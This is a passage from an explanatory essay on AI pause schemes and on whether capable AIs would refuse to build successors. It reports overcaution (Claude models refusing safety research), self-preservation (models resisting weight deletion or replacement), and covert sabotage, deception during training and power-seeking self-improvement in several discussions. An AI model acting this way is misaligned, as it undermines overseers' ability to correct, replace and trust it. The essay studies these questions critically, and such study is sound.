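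Better computer security, for example, makes sense if the new AI is a much stronger version of today's, but it would do far less against AI that builds and runs its own factories. If AI understood the world in ways that humans couldn't, asking people to approve its plans might be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Testing whether people can supervise today's models wouldn't settle whether they could supervise such an AI. Conitzer wants a clearer way of thinking about these outcomes before anyone proceeds. He has the impression that even enthusiasts for automated alignment research don't feel ready.

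A pause could require developers to meet everyone's conditions, but then it might never end. If there are ten independent conditions and each has a 90 per cent chance of being met within five years, the chance that all ten are met by then is about 35 per cent. If it required only the conditions that everyone accepts, the pause would end sooner, but those conditions might not cover the most important danger.

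A pause with no agreed end might become permanent by default. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, another short delay seems sensible. The people in charge might also always be fairly young and healthy, so they would lose little by waiting while the old and sick kept dying. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but thinks this is less likely if one international body controls the timing. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would welcome a permanent pause, but many others would have agreed only to a temporary one.

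A pause could also collapse early. If a major power has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, the pause has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 4 per cent chance of lasting thirty. The chance of leaving would probably rise as years passed without a disaster, because the pause would start to look unnecessary even if it was the reason nothing had happened. Bostrom warns that people who conclude that one pause was pointless will be less willing to accept another when they need it.

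With a fixed term, everyone would know what they were agreeing to, but developers could use the time to prepare to restart on the day it expired, whether or not the danger had passed. Governments could instead agree to a term of, say, two years, and renew it only if an independent body named the conditions that developers had not yet met. They would still have to settle in advance whether the pause ends or continues if they can't agree on renewal. If it ends, any one government can stop the pause by refusing to renew, and if it continues, any one can prolong it indefinitely.

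## Could the machines themselves end the sequence?

All of these plans rely on people to halt development and keep it halted. In Lem's novel, however, Golem XIV interrupts its own growth. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a real AI able to build a more capable successor might also hold back, because the successor could threaten it just as it could threaten people. Salib treats words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and his argument only requires an AI that acts as if it had goals.

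### Why a capable AI might refuse

Salib starts from the usual argument that advanced AI is dangerous. A system can be very capable whatever its goals. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to prevent others from switching it off. It is also hard to make sure that a capable system has the goals its maker intended. None of these claims depends on the maker being human.

Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips, and the AI considers building a better AI to succeed it. If the first AI gives the successor a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for metal. If it gives the successor the same goal but rewards it only for the clips the successor makes, they will still compete. The first AI might instead tie both machines to one measure of success, so that neither can do well at the other's expense.

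Salib thinks even this could fail, because AI systems often learn goals that only accompanied success during training. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The paper clip AI might similarly learn to value bending metal, while its successor finds that casting is more efficient and learns to value that instead. The company would get more clips, but the first AI would lose its metal to a stronger machine that uses it in a way the first AI doesn't value. The same could happen if the AI retrained itself instead of building a separate successor.

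This can stop the sequence only if the AI has goals that it acts to protect, sees the danger, is unable to align its successor, and is free to refuse.

### Does it see the danger in time?

According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning what it builds.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger at first sight |
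|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk, improves, aligns | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Sees the risk, aligns, improves | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improves, sees the risk, aligns | Improves for a while, then waits | Moderate |
| Improves, aligns, sees the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Aligns, then gains the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

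He considers the first order by far the most likely. Most people can understand why AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

But an AI system could improve AI by trial and error, keeping whatever training method scores best, without any idea that it has goals of its own. Salib accepts that people might build such a tool and calls it a serious danger, though he doesn't count it as self-improvement. Whether or not it counts, such a tool can't be relied on to stop by itself.

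Salib also observed that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, including the risk one AI poses to another. Yet much more capable models now do a good deal of the research behind their own successors. They may not have the kind of goals he has in mind, or they may be able to recite the argument without acting on it. His prediction could still come true, because AI does not yet match people at everything, but METR's figures for Anthropic show progress speeding up as AI gets closer to that point.

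### Improving in small steps

An AI that was wary of successors might still improve itself in ways that seemed safe. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) describes about 30 kinds of improvement, at levels that run from hardware through learning and code to the AI's goals. Turchin calls some of them evolutionary, meaning that they are gradual and mostly leave the core of the system alone. Examples are getting more chips, reading more and writing a program for a particular task. Revolutionary changes, such as rewriting the core, bring most of the gains, but the AI may crash or create a new version that it can't switch off. Turchin expects an AI to prefer evolutionary changes unless it is under threat.

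If each of the 30 kinds of improvement doubled the AI's power and the gains multiplied, the total would be more than a billionfold. Turchin's figures are guesses, and the gains would probably overlap, since faster chips and better code may relieve the same bottleneck. But even ten doublings would give a thousandfold gain. An AI that refused to build a successor could therefore still become dangerous by improving itself.

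Salib replies to two versions of this objection. An AI that copies itself may create rivals, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. A copy that wants to maximise the metal *it* bends will compete with the original. An AI that wants faster hardware might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Running much faster could also change its priorities. These replies are reasonable for an AI with selfish goals that has to make its own chips, but weaker when a company is willing to supply the chips and run thousands of copies.

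Small steps are also hard to check. Turchin gives the example of a chess program whose new version wins 50.5 per cent of its games against the old one. Ignoring draws, it would take about 40,000 games to make luck an unlikely explanation. A slight change in an AI's goals could be at least as hard to detect, and there is no score to measure it by. If each of 100 changes has a 1 per cent chance of altering the goals unnoticed, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. A careful AI would have some reason to stop even when each step is small. A less careful one might not notice the drift, and the final version would have no reason to regret it.

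### Could it align its own successor?

An AI that could align its successor would have no reason to delay building it. Salib answers that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. But people have to give a machine human values, whereas an AI only needs a successor that resembles itself.

That may be much easier. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a LessWrong post, argues for the position in its title, and one commenter points out that the best methods available to the AI are the ones that produced it. If it reuses them with small changes, the result may well be similar. Another commenter suggests that a machine only slightly cleverer than people might solve alignment outright. Salib hopes that people would solve it first, because the AI would be stuck at about their level. But he acknowledges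 that millions of human-level copies working together could amount to a superintelligence, so people might be at a disadvantage.

The AI may also decide that the risk is worth taking. Turchin considers an AI that wants to take power from people. It should improve itself only if its chance of surviving the change, multiplied by its chance of success afterwards, is higher than its current chance of success. If improvement would raise its chance of success from 30 to 90 per cent, it should go ahead when its chance of surviving the change is above one in three. If its developer is about to shut it down, so that its current chance of success falls to 5 per cent, it should attempt the same improvement even with a 6 per cent chance of surviving it.

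Companies replace their models every few months. The LessWrong post treats this as a reason for a model to refuse to help design its successor, because helping guarantees its own replacement. But if the company will replace the model either way, refusing may not save it, and it might do better to help and try to pass on its goals.

### How current models treat their successors

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's attitude to replacement depends on what it takes itself to be. They trained each of five openly available models to give one of five answers when asked what "I" refers to: its weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training examples stated what the model was and what would end it, but contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

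The models nevertheless became protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. When a maintainer proposed deleting every copy of a model's weights, the versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the originals. They approved 74 per cent of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy, but only 18 per cent if the replacement was an unrelated model. The original models approved 58 per cent of the proposals involving an unrelated model, so they don't seem to have had much of the attachment that Salib's argument needs.

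Hao and Ho also gave the models control over a successor. The original models left control to the operator 96 per cent of the time, while some of the trained versions chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of cases. So giving a model a stronger sense of self may make it resist a successor it doesn't identify with, but it may also make it try to turn the successor into itself. A model that identified with its whole family would count later generations as itself and have little reason to end the sequence. The models were choosing between options in written scenarios, and a model that was really building a successor might behave differently.

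*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Researchers gave four 2025 models from Anthropic and OpenAI the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company. Each model had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself, and had opportunities to sabotage the work. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a sample of them found no real sabotage.

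Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help. They sometimes said that an AI should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. That sounds like the reluctance Salib predicted, but they refused about as often overall when the work concerned a different model. (A different model might also replace them, so this doesn't rule out self-protection.)

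The purpose of the research mattered much more. The two Claude models were far more likely to refuse safety research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, than general work such as improving its mathematics. Souly and colleagues had picked safety tasks that seemed likely to provoke unusual behaviour, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, the models were more reluctant to do work that might make a successor safer than work that would make it more capable, which is close to the opposite of what a safe stop requires.

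The tests could also have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is sure nobody will catch it. But other evidence also suggests that models are willing to help. For example, when Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align a more capable model, it did much of the work.

### Is it free to refuse?

A developer can respond to a refusal by asking again. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the time, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will agree at least once in 22 independent attempts. In the British tests, models working alone sometimes gave in after two or three automatic reminders to continue. Outside the tests, a researcher persuaded Sonnet 4.5 to do a task it had refused by explaining in writing why the research mattered, though the early version of Opus 4.5 still refused.

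*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* concedes that developers can also retrain the model. A commenter replies that this might fail if the AI can tell training from real work and behaves differently in each. That may be true, but an AI that kept its objections by hiding them during training would be deceiving its developers, which would be a much more serious problem for them than slow research.

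Competition gives an AI another reason to continue. One commenter expects an AI to reason, as companies do, that if it holds back, another company's AI will go ahead. Training may also favour AIs that believe their alignment methods work, because that belief makes them more productive. Another commenter replies that more capable AIs should be less uncertain about the danger than people are. Greater certainty would help in a stag hunt, but each AI would still need to know what the others would do.

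Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people. They might show one another their code, or infer that an exact copy will make the same choice. The first AI able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with. But he admits that AIs may not be able to understand one another's code. An AI that could read a rival's goals well enough to trust it could probably read its successor's goals too, and would then have less reason to hold back. Exact copies could coordinate within one company, but competing companies' models are not copies of one another, and the companies are often only months apart.

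According to a commenter, people playing misaligned AIs in one tabletop exercise declined to build superintelligences because they doubted they could control them. This shows that people find the argument natural when they imagine themselves as the machine, but it is much weaker evidence of what a trained model would do.

### Whom would the stop suit?

Even an AI that did refuse to build its successor would stop only when the next generation threatened its own goals, which could be well past the danger threshold. Salib himself thinks that AI short of superintelligence could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic. The pause would also end once the AI learned to align a successor with itself, whether or not that successor was safe for people.

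Salib suggests that a few such AIs might go further and prevent people from building anything more capable, by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. He sees this as a way machines might save people from themselves. But AIs that could do this reliably would already have escaped human control. If they did it secretly, researchers might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary lull in progress and not realise they had limited time to solve alignment.

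An AI could also use a refusal as a bargaining tool. One player recalls that in another exercise, the American AI stopped working on more capable systems until people it trusted were in charge of the company. It was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. How good such a stop was for everyone else would depend on the AI's goals. If those goals were good for people, the AI might stop at a good point, but its developers would already have had to align it.

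An AI that openly declined to train its successor without human approval would be more useful, because it would leave the decision to people. Some of the Claude models' refusals were of this kind. Turchin proposes training AI not to modify itself on a large scale and restricting its access to its own code, though he notes that this does nothing about teams that don't take these precautions. An AI's refusal would also help only if people listened to it, and one commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that a company would pause because its automated alignment researcher said it had to. The AI's best reasons might be hard for people to follow, and the company's leaders would press their staff to train the objections out of it.
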